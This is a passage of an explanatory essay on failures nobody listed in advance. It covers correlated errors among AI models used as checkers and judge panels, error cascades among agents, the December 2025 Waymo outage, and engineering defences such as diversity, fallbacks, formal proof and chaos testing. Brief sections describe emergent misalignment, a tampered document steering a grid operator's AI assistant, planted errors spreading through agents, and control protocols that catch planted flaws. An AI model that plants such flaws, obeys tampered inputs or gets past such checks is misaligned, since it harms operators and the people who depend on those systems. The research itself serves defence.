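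Human vision is good evidence that the number of dimensions alone isn't to blame. People look at the same pictures and stay accurate across many distortions, which Geirhos and colleagues say shows that good general performance is possible. Geometry also explains little about Go, where an attacker has to play legal moves and can't make thousands of imperceptible changes. KataGo failed to learn a pattern, the ring, that amateurs pick up easily, which is almost the reverse of the problem Ilyas and colleagues described.

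Over-specialisation of the kind HOT describes fits the Go results and parts of the picture experiments. In the simple model, it also combines with the other two explanations. Training that rewards only accuracy on undisturbed examples leads the classifier to rely on the weak features, because they give 97.7 percent accuracy and the strong one gives only 90. The classifier gains accuracy but becomes extremely sensitive to an attack that was not part of its training. None of this explains why a language model comes to depend on a single weight.

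### Where the comparison with HOT breaks down

A neural network is trained without an explicit list of hazards like the forest designer's spark map. Its developers collect examples, often without knowing everything they contain, and the frequency of each type of example implies its probability. The Ariane engineers could identify the three variables they had left unprotected, but a reviewer could not have found a similar decision in KataGo because its developer never decided to leave ring-shaped groups unprotected.

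It is also unclear what scarce resource in a neural network corresponds to the firebreaks. Tramèr and Boneh found that a network trained against two attacks was less robust to each than a network trained against that attack alone. But Geirhos and colleagues' networks handled eight distortions well at once, and a language model that still works after losing half its weights does not seem short of weights. Networks that failed may more often have lacked suitable training examples than capacity.

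The spark map is enough to locate the forest's weak places, but researchers usually have to attack a trained network to find its weak points. The results of Zhang and colleagues are only a first step towards predicting them. These experiments don't test HOT's prediction that losses follow a power law, because they measured how often networks fail, not how much damage each failure does.

Emergent misalignment fits HOT worst of all. A HOT system fails because its preparation was too specific, whereas a model fine-tuned on risky financial data generalizes far too broadly from that narrow training. More varied examples in the original training might not prevent this, because fine-tuning later changes the model's weights.

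## What can go wrong when many AI systems depend on one another?

A weakness in a trained model does more damage when many services use the same model or when other systems act on its output. If ten hospitals use one language model to sort referral letters and the model misreads a certain abbreviation, all ten misfile the same kind of letter. This is a common-mode failure, like that of Ariane's two units. Errors can also cascade within a single hospital. One program might summarise a letter wrongly, a second might book an appointment based on the summary, and a third might order tests for that appointment. Catching the wrong summary early would prevent the later errors, but fixing the sorting at one of the ten hospitals would not help the other nine.

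### Do different models make different mistakes?

Many developers use a second language model to check the first, because people are slower and cost more. The check is useful only if the second model detects the first one's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models on one public leaderboard and 71 on another. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. On the larger one, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

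Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree on wrong answers more often than these chance rates. But more accurate models had a larger share of their mistakes in common, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for shared developers and designs. When one model graded the others, it accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself.

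Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how much this weakens a check. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which two checkers miss an error, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated. Then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

The table applies it to two checkers that each miss 5 percent of errors.

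| Correlation between misses | Errors that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 95% |
| 0.26 | 1.5% | 70% |
| 0.36 | 2.0% | 61% |
| 1 | 5% | 0% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two middle correlations on 15 openly available models, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. The correlation averaged 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. At 0.26, two checkers both miss the same error about six times as often as a designer would expect from multiplying their error rates.

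Choosing a checker from another family helped less than these figures suggest. The share of false claims that both checkers accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. For individual pairs, the share ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, partly because some checkers were much more accurate than others. A developer who picks a checker by its maker alone may therefore end up with a worse one.

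Shared errors are also hard to find without an answer key. Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test in which both checkers judge two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept the false statement and reject the true one, the test can't distinguish them from two checkers that are right.

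### How much is a panel of models worth?

Some developers ask a whole panel of models to vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, and a standard formula from survey statistics converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

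n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2.

This number can't exceed 1/0.39, or about 2.6, however many models join the panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. The panel scored 72.0 percent overall, and its best member scored 71.8 percent. Kohli drew a third of the items from the ones that people disagreed on most, so some of the models' "errors" may be defensible readings.

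Other panels gave similar numbers. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li (2026) found that 32 models had about two effective votes when measured by whether their answers were right or wrong, but up to 6.5 by one comparison with the spread of human opinion. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 combinations of model and instructions had about 2.6 effective votes. That panel still did better than any of its members, so a panel can be useful even when most of its votes are redundant.

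The correlation between pairs of models also isn't enough to predict how often all of them fail at once. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2 percent, about twice the 2.3 percent that the correlations between pairs predicted. Any system that chooses among the models' answers, by voting or any other method, can therefore get at most 94.8 percent of these problems right. The 5.2 percent figure is uncertain because 17 is a small number and a mistake in the answer key would also count as a failure of every model.

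The correlation between models varies greatly with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the correlation between Claude and Gemini over 62 tasks was only 0.12, while a group of other models averaged 0.90. A developer therefore has to measure it for the specific models and task.

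Common-mode errors can also matter when AI systems aren't checking one another. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers had ranked applicants at random, 0.75^20, or about 0.3 percent, would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and human recruiters would also agree with one another about many of them, so shared errors explain only part of the difference.

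### How errors spread among agents

An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, often with tools such as a web browser. Developers build groups of agents in which, for example, one plans the work, another does it and a third reviews it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that such groups are prone to cascading failures because a model's abilities are uneven in ways that people don't expect. An agent that handles hard problems well may fail at an easy one without warning, and the agents after it build on its faulty result.

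*From Spark to Fire* (2026) tested how an error spreads through groups of AI agents in six software frameworks. The researchers planted one error in the instructions of the agent that receives the task and tracked how many agents adopted it. In frameworks that arrange agents in a chain, the error advanced one step at a time. Repeated mentions of the error reinforced one another where agents heard from several others. The error eventually reached every agent in five of the six frameworks, including in groups with agents assigned to review the work.

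Like a computer virus, the error spreads through a network if each misled agent misleads more than one other on average. If each agent passes its work to three others, reviewers have to get the acceptance rate for a false statement below a third to stop the error. Cutting the rate from 50 to 40 percent only slows it down. The experiment was a severe test, however, because agents are built to follow their instructions, and an ordinary mistake in a message would carry less authority.

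Detecting an error is also easier than repairing it. Rahman (2026), in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*, ran 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies through a chain of three stages, all using the model GLM-5.2. One stage made a decision, another audited it, and the last was supposed to resolve any problem. Rahman damaged the evidence by compressing it, removing parts of it or adding contradictions.

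Whenever the audit stage produced output in the required format, it reported the damage. The final stage never recovered a successful result from damaged evidence. The damage did not make the outputs less likely to fit the required format, so a program that checked only the format would have passed them on. Rahman ran the experiment once, with one model, and scored it from the model's own reports. The result is also weak evidence about chains in which the last stage can go back to the original records, an obvious remedy for missing evidence.

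How agents are arranged probably matters too. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical agents, cites studies which found that groups sharing one pool of information are the most vulnerable, while decentralised groups absorb local errors better.

### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Up to 130,000 customers lost power, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Traffic lights went dark, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the streets.

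Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car first asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for an answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that Saturday, but they sent so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

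The timeline below combines a filing by Waymo (2026) to the California regulator with the city's account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about noon | Traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
| About 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters arriving at the burning substation have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
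| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
| After 5:14 p.m. | A stopped Waymo car blocks an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about driverless cars |

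A small excess of requests can cause long waits. Suppose remote assistants can answer ten requests a minute from cars and normally receive six. If a blackout doubles the requests to 12, the backlog grows by two every minute. After half an hour, 60 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait six minutes. The assistants normally have 40 percent of their capacity to spare, which would be ample if cars needed help at unrelated times, but a blackout makes many cars need it at once.

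The backlog was therefore a common-mode failure of a safeguard, but the stopped cars also caused further delays. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car separately handles such dependencies badly.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which they seemed unable to proceed without help. After more than 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo notes that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops. A summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, lists more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, apparently counting each stop as a separate car.

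SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold. The city thinks its count is too low, because staff had more urgent work than keeping records. It also concedes that it can't fully separate the effect of the cars from that of the power cut.

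Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that the outage disrupted mobile phone networks, which the cars need to reach their assistants. In its own accounts, Waymo blames the volume of requests and doesn't mention lost connections. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the problem appeared to be operational management rather than a software failure in the cars. The timeline supports his view, since the same cars had coped for about five hours. The hotline had also failed before, on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

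Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to notify its cars that a whole region has lost power. A Waymo director said at a city hearing in March 2026 that cars notified of such an outage no longer need to request help at dark junctions (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This removes the cause of that backlog, but Waymo's cars later got stuck for other reasons. Dozens were stranded in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). Campbell (2026) reports in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that flooded streets stopped several more that November.

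### What might happen in critical infrastructure

Robotaxis are a fairly mild case, because a car can usually stop and wait. Researchers worry more about electricity, water, hospitals and banks. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) argue in *SoK*, a review of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, that seemingly independent organisations may rely on the same models, data or updates, so one fault or successful attack could reach them all. Failures could also travel between sectors through shared data and automated decisions that maps of cables and pipes don't show.

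In one hypothetical scenario, a power grid operator uses an AI assistant to diagnose faults. An attacker tampers with a document that the assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is plausible but unsafe. The operator, tired and under time pressure, accepts it. The action puts more stress on neighbouring parts of the grid, while other automated tools reuse the same false information and delay the repair. Each step is plausible, but this is a thought experiment, with no estimate of how likely the whole sequence is.

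Claims of catastrophe need even more evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that dependence on shared models could make failures correlated. They add that to establish a catastrophe, one would also have to show that the failure spreads, that people can't interrupt it and that society can't recover. Axios' concern that hundreds of frozen robotaxis could block streets after an earthquake is also a projection, but it is much closer to what happened in San Francisco.

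AI could also make infrastructure safer by finding and repairing faults faster. Amazon's engineers took 50 minutes to identify the cause of their October 2025 outage, and Spanish grid operators had to reconnect reactors by hand while the voltage was rising. A program that recognised either problem in seconds could have prevented some of the damage. Thapa and colleagues list fast detection and support for human operators among AI's defensive uses, but they describe these as capabilities and priorities and don't measure whether they have shortened or prevented outages. Rahman's experiment suggests that faster detection may not bring faster repair.

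Shared software makes repairs faster. Waymo's cars all asked for help at once because they ran the same software, but this also let the company change the whole fleet's behaviour with one update, which it began rolling out within days. Nobody could retrain several hundred human taxi drivers that quickly. The drawback is that a faulty update would reach every car just as fast.

Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting what an AI system in critical infrastructure can do, partly by requiring human approval for some actions. Waymo's confirmation checks were such a safeguard, and they failed because too many cars needed approval at the same time. Operators that require approval therefore need to know how many requests their staff can answer in an emergency, when every system may need approval at once.

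## How can a system be designed for hazards nobody has listed?

Designers can't aim protection at the cause of a hazard nobody has thought of, but they can limit how far damage spreads, combine parts that fail differently, prove that certain failures are impossible, and prepare people to improvise. Each method replaces a long list of hazards with a shorter list of assumptions, and works only against hazards that leave those assumptions true.

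### Limiting the damage

Engineers can limit the damage from an unlisted hazard by dividing a system into compartments, much as a firebreak contains a fire whatever started it. Suppose a company runs eight servers and assigns each customer to two of them, and one customer's requests crash any server that handles them. If the servers form four fixed pairs, a quarter of the customers lose their service. If the company instead spreads its customers evenly over all 28 possible pairs, only the one in 28 assigned to the same pair as that customer lose both servers. Amazon's engineers call this shuffle sharding, and it works even if nobody knows what was wrong with the requests.

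It also requires spare capacity. Many other customers lose one of their two servers and rely on the other, so each of the six surviving servers has to carry about 29 percent more load. If they can't, they overload too, and the failure spreads.

Spare capacity protects against almost anything that raises demand or removes parts. Sometimes such caution requires only a small sacrifice, as in the COLD forest, which gave up little of its average yield. But spare capacity usually costs money every day and looks like waste until something goes wrong. David Woods, who studies how people manage complex systems, says organisations tend to turn every improvement into more output until they are working at their limit again.

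A circuit breaker in software blocks requests to a service that keeps failing. It might wait 30 seconds, let a few requests through as a test, and resume normal traffic if they succeed. This can end an overload that retries would otherwise sustain, whether it began with a surge, a slow disk or a programming error. But the breaker also blocks requests that would have succeeded, and people may change their behaviour because of it. On 4 January 2016, China introduced a stock market breaker that paused trading after a 5 percent fall and ended it for the day after a 7 percent fall. Trading ended early on two of the first four days, possibly because investors rushed to sell before the next halt, and the regulator then suspended the breaker.

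Companies can limit the damage from their own changes by releasing each update to a few machines first. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent Windows computers around the world an update that made the company's software read a 21st input value when it had received only 20. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, although CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. If the update had gone to 1 percent of those computers first, about 85,000 would have crashed before engineers could stop the release. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases for such updates.

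A small first group reveals common faults but can miss rare ones. If a fault affects one computer in 10,000, a first group of 1,000 has only about a 10 percent chance of including an affected one. Staging also doesn't help against a fault that appears on a certain date, because every computer reaches that date at the same time. It also delays urgent security fixes, which leaves the waiting computers open to attack.

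### Programs that fail differently

Ariane 5 lost both inertial units because they ran identical software. An obvious remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a voter takes the majority answer. The usual estimate of its benefit assumes that the programs fail independently.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, then ran it on a million more. Six programs never failed, and even the worst succeeded on 99 percent of the tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test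 1,255 times, compared with about 126 times expected if the failures had been independent.

The pairs of programs differed enormously. Each pair in the table has one program from each university.

| Programs | Failures of each in a million tests | Joint failures expected if independent | Actual joint failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 12 | 2,297 and 427 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 |
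| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2 | 325 |
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 |

Program 20 failed on every test that program 8 failed, although the two students who wrote them had studied at different universities.

Diversity still helped on average. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that a single program failed on about 700 tests, while at least two of three randomly chosen programs failed on about 37. Voting would have reduced failures by a factor of about 19, but if the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been more than 600.

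About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. More than one student forgot that three points lie on a line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as zero. Some parts of the problem were probably hard for everyone. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group also made several of the shared mistakes.

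The programs had at most about 1,000 lines, so the figures may not apply to larger systems. Knight and Leveson had also corrected the specification beforehand, so the experiment could not measure how often separate teams make the same mistake because their specification is wrong. The specification for Ariane's inertial unit, for example, omitted Ariane 5's trajectory, so a second team working from it would not have known the trajectory either.

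Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish that programs fail independently when a system must almost never fail. If they are right, the designer of such a system can't use testing to pick out pairs of programs that fail independently.

Diversity is easier to use where a system only has to notice a disagreement and can then stop safely. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red when two programs gave different results. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings. If their outputs differed too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could still land using backup procedures. Two programs that make different mistakes can still raise the alarm, whereas a voting system needs a majority of its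 programs to be correct. However, a harmless disagreement can also stop the trains.

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made extra versions cheap enough that people are trying the idea again, though the models make many of the same errors. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) had AI agents build two separate checkers for each file format. Some errors that a single checker would have hidden showed up as disagreements between the two, but the researchers did not assume that the remaining errors were independent.

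### Unlike parts with overlapping jobs

Biologists use the term degeneracy for parts that can do the same job under some conditions but different jobs under others. For example, cells can break down glucose through two different chemical pathways, and each can substitute for the other, although their overall effects differ. A backup that differs from the original may not share its weaknesses, as an identical spare would.

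Whitacre (2010) explains another advantage in *Degeneracy*, using a model in which each agent can do two kinds of task. Suppose nine workers handle three kinds of task, and two tasks of each kind normally arrive. One day, five of the first kind arrive. If three workers specialise in each kind, two tasks go undone while two workers stand idle. If each worker can do two kinds, with three workers for each pair of kinds, the nine can do all nine tasks. Spare capacity for one kind of work then protects against a surge in another, so nobody has to predict which kind will surge.

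Whitacre argues that planned systems often lack such overlap because engineers give each part one job to keep cause and effect easy to follow. Overlapping jobs make a system harder to predict and test. They can also let an overload in one kind of work draw workers away from the others, just as links between power grids can spread load as well as relieve it. Whitacre's evidence comes mainly from biology and abstract simulations, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how much of the robustness of living things is due to degeneracy.

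### A simple fallback

A designer can pair one complex program with a much simpler backup instead of making several complex programs. Lui Sha and colleagues developed this approach, the Simplex architecture, at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A complex controller runs the machine in normal conditions. A small monitor checks the machine's state and switches to a simple, verified controller before the state leaves safe limits. Sha cited the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight controller had a backup based on the control rules of the older 747.

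The limits must leave the backup enough room to recover. Suppose a car travels towards a wall at 20 metres per second, and its backup controller can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. Suppose also that the monitor checks ten times a second, and that the complex controller could accelerate at 3 metres per second squared between checks. The car might then travel 2 metres before the next check and need 41.2 metres to stop, so the backup must take over when the wall is about 43 metres away.

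The monitor protects against any fault in the complex controller, including ones nobody has imagined, because it responds whenever the car gets too close, whatever the cause. But this only works if the backup works and the sensors are right. If the road is icy and the brakes are only half as effective, the car still hits the wall at about 14 metres per second. A backup for Ariane 5's main computer would have received the same false attitude data from the same units.

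Nobody has an equation that predicts what a general-purpose AI model's answer or email will lead to, as the equation for braking distance predicts where a car will stop. Designers can instead limit the model's actions, using an ordinary program that doesn't need to predict what the model will do. An agent might be allowed to read files and draft changes, but not to delete anything, spend more than 100 euros per purchase or send data outside the company. Actions that are harmless individually can still add up to harm, as with 100 purchases of 90 euros each. A cap on total spending prevents this, but no such rule catches bad medical advice.

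The model also needs a safe fallback. Stopping is usually safe for an agent drafting a report, but not for one halfway through moving a company's database, or for a taxi in the middle of a junction. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues proposed passing suspicious work to a weaker but more trusted model or to a person. In their experiments on programming problems, this kept out planted flaws better than simpler arrangements did. But the weaker model is not a verified controller in Sha's sense, because nobody has proved what it will do.

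### Proof and its assumptions

A mathematical proof can cover cases nobody has imagined. In formal verification, someone writes a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, and then proves that the program meets it for every permitted input. A small program, the proof checker, checks each step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that a language model can therefore write the proofs, since the checker rejects invalid ones.

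Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. The libraries already had fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs, and Anthropic turned these tests into specifications. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the tested programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 megabytes. There are about 10^241 possible inputs of just 100 bytes, so no amount of testing could try them all. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that, while building the proofs, Claude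 also found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed.

*Pre-QED* (2026) explains that the guarantee covers exactly the calls that each fuzz test makes to a library, so it doesn't cover a program that uses the library differently. The proofs assume a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and of the Linux operating system. According to OpenNET, the cases they leave out include programs that run several threads at once, libraries that load while a program is running, and hardware that misbehaves. A program that never crashes can still give wrong answers.

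A valid proof offers no protection once its assumptions fail. An engineer could have proved that the velocity conversion in Ariane's software never overflows on Ariane 4's trajectory, but that proof would not have prevented the Ariane 5 crash, because Ariane 5 flew a different trajectory.

A test of lean-zip, a file compression program, shows what proof can achieve. AI agents wrote both the program and a proof that decompressing a compressed file restores the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes had Claude fuzz the program more than 105 million times. Claude found no memory errors in the proved code. But it could crash the part that opens archives, which nobody had proved correct, and it found a serious flaw in the runtime, the underlying software that every Lean program uses. The runtime added 24 bytes to each request for memory. For the largest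 possible request, the sum wrapped around to 23 bytes, and the program tried to write far more data than that.

Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found the same weak spots in 2017, when they reported 16 bugs in three formally verified distributed systems. Most came from wrong assumptions about neighbouring components, and two were in the specifications (Colyer, 2017, *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems*). The team searched for more than eight months without finding a bug in the verified protocols themselves (Faria, 2017, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*).

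As proofs become easier to produce, more of the risk lies in the specification. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, proved important security properties of the messaging app Signal with about 6.5 million lines of proof. A reviewer doesn't need to read the proof, but the result depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions that the checker can't confirm. Errors in specifications are common even in collections that researchers use to test verification tools. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) found defects in 8.5 percent of the specifications in one collection and 11.2 percent in another. Testing the specifications on examples exposed 13 of the defects in nine minutes.

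*Vero* (2026) found 38 such defects in 9 of 43 projects. Claude Opus 4.8 found 33 of them and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, found 30, including 25 that both found. If the two had searched independently, the estimated total would be 33 × 30/25 ≈ 40, leaving about two undiscovered, but more remain if they tend to miss the same defects.

*After Cheap Discovery*, a 2026 paper, warns that when a proof fails shortly before a release, a company may weaken the specification until the proof passes. Such a change is hard to detect because it looks like ordinary engineering judgement. The paper recommends reviewing changes to specifications as strictly as changes to code. It also argues that writing a specification is useful in itself because it forces engineers to state early which data a program may trust.

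The word "verified" can mislead buyers. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic of the verified cryptography library libcrux, complained that a bug in one of the library's internal components had made the library produce wrong outputs. Bhargavan (2026), writing for the library's maker in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, announced clearer documentation of what the company verifies and what it assumes. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, proposes that people name the verified properties instead of calling software verified. Alderson and Doyle similarly object to calling a whole system robust.

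### Preparing to adapt

Some surprises will get past every design, and then people have to respond. Woods uses the term graceful extensibility for a system's ability to stretch, rather than suddenly collapse, when events go beyond what it was prepared for. In his theory, the main danger is saturation, the point at which people have no responses left. They need to notice that they are approaching it and get help from neighbouring groups before they reach it. A crowded hospital emergency department, for example, can call in staff and ask other wards to take patients early.

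Operators can see that a system is running out of capacity to respond even when they don't know the cause. In San Francisco, Waymo could have tracked how fast its queue of help requests was growing without knowing why the cars were sending them. But neighbouring units can help only if they have staff to spare and permission to put their own goals second. Improvising can also make things worse when people misread the situation, as the operators at Three Mile Island did. Woods's evidence is mostly case studies, which can't show how often similar efforts failed.

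Chaos engineering tests how a system responds to faults by causing them deliberately. Around 2010, Netflix built a program, Chaos Monkey, that shut down randomly chosen servers during working hours, when engineers were available to fix any problems. In a typical experiment, engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many customers start a video each second. They predict that it will stay steady, cause a fault for a small share of the traffic, and stop the experiment if the measure drops.

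The engineers still have to choose which faults to cause, so this method also starts from a list. But it can prepare a system for unlisted causes that have the same effect as a listed one, because a server that disappears needs replacing whether its power supply failed or someone deleted it by mistake. The experiments take skilled people's time and can cause an outage. Tests that only switch servers off would miss a component that keeps running but sends false data.

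Deliberately causing faults in a system can reveal errors that a proof of its design does not rule out. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes bugs in programs based on Raft, a widely used method for keeping several computers in agreement. Raft has a formal specification, but it covers only the core of the method, and programmers have to fill in the rest. Antithesis sells testing software, so it has an interest in reporting such bugs.

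Netflix also practised moving its traffic out of an entire Amazon region. When DynamoDB failed in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited these exercises. This is encouraging, but Netflix may also have had better engineers or more spare capacity than other customers. A fair test would randomly choose which of a set of similar services receive deliberate faults, then compare how many outages each group later has from causes nobody had practised for. Such controlled evidence is scarce for all of these methods. Knight and Leveson's experiment is one of the few exceptions, but it tested short programs written by students.

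Companies can check more easily whether their recovery procedures work at all. In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, which stores other companies' code, accidentally deleted data from its main database. The company had five ways of backing up or copying its data, but then found that none was working reliably. It recovered most of the data from a copy that an engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier. A practice recovery would probably have revealed the broken backups beforehand, without anyone having to predict how the data would be lost.

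## What can testing prove about failures never seen?

One practice recovery would probably have exposed GitLab's broken backups, because they failed so often. Most dangerous failures are rarer, and a system may pass thousands of tests before one appears. A long run of tests without a failure still limits how often the system can plausibly fail, even from causes nobody has listed. More tests without a failure lower that limit, but it applies in practice only to the extent that the tests resemble actual use.

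### The 3/n bound

Suppose each test fails with the same probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still plausible after a clean run, a tester can set this chance to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

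After 1,000 tests without a failure, the tester can claim with 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than 0.3 percent of the time. This means that if the true failure rate were higher, all 1,000 tests would pass at most 5 percent of the time. The 95 percent is not the probability that the rate is below 0.3 percent. To calculate that probability, the tester would also need to estimate how likely each failure rate was before testing.

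The bound requires no list of hazards. It covers failures from any cause, as long as the cause occurs as often in the tests as in use and the tester notices the failure.

### A billion hours without a failure

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a common requirement for civil airliners: fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. This still leaves about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

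By the 3/n bound, a test of this requirement needs 3 billion hours without a failure. That is about 340,000 years on one machine, or 340 years on 1,000 machines. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a 10-hour flight. At that rate, 10,000 machines running together would take 114 years on average to produce one failure.

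Engineers could instead fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six programs. In one, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. For the other programs, it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

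Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, the average time between failures grew 3.6-fold while the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault.

Faster testing helps with systems that rarely have to act. If a program receives one input a month and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, testing to Butler and Finelli's target takes only 16 days. But flight controllers process at least ten inputs a second, so engineers can't speed up testing for them this way.

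Computers have become much faster since then. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that engineers can now simulate very long tests, but pointed out that more of the doubt then concerns the simulator and the program that checks the results. They also rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on what anyone can demonstrate. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

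### 275 million miles

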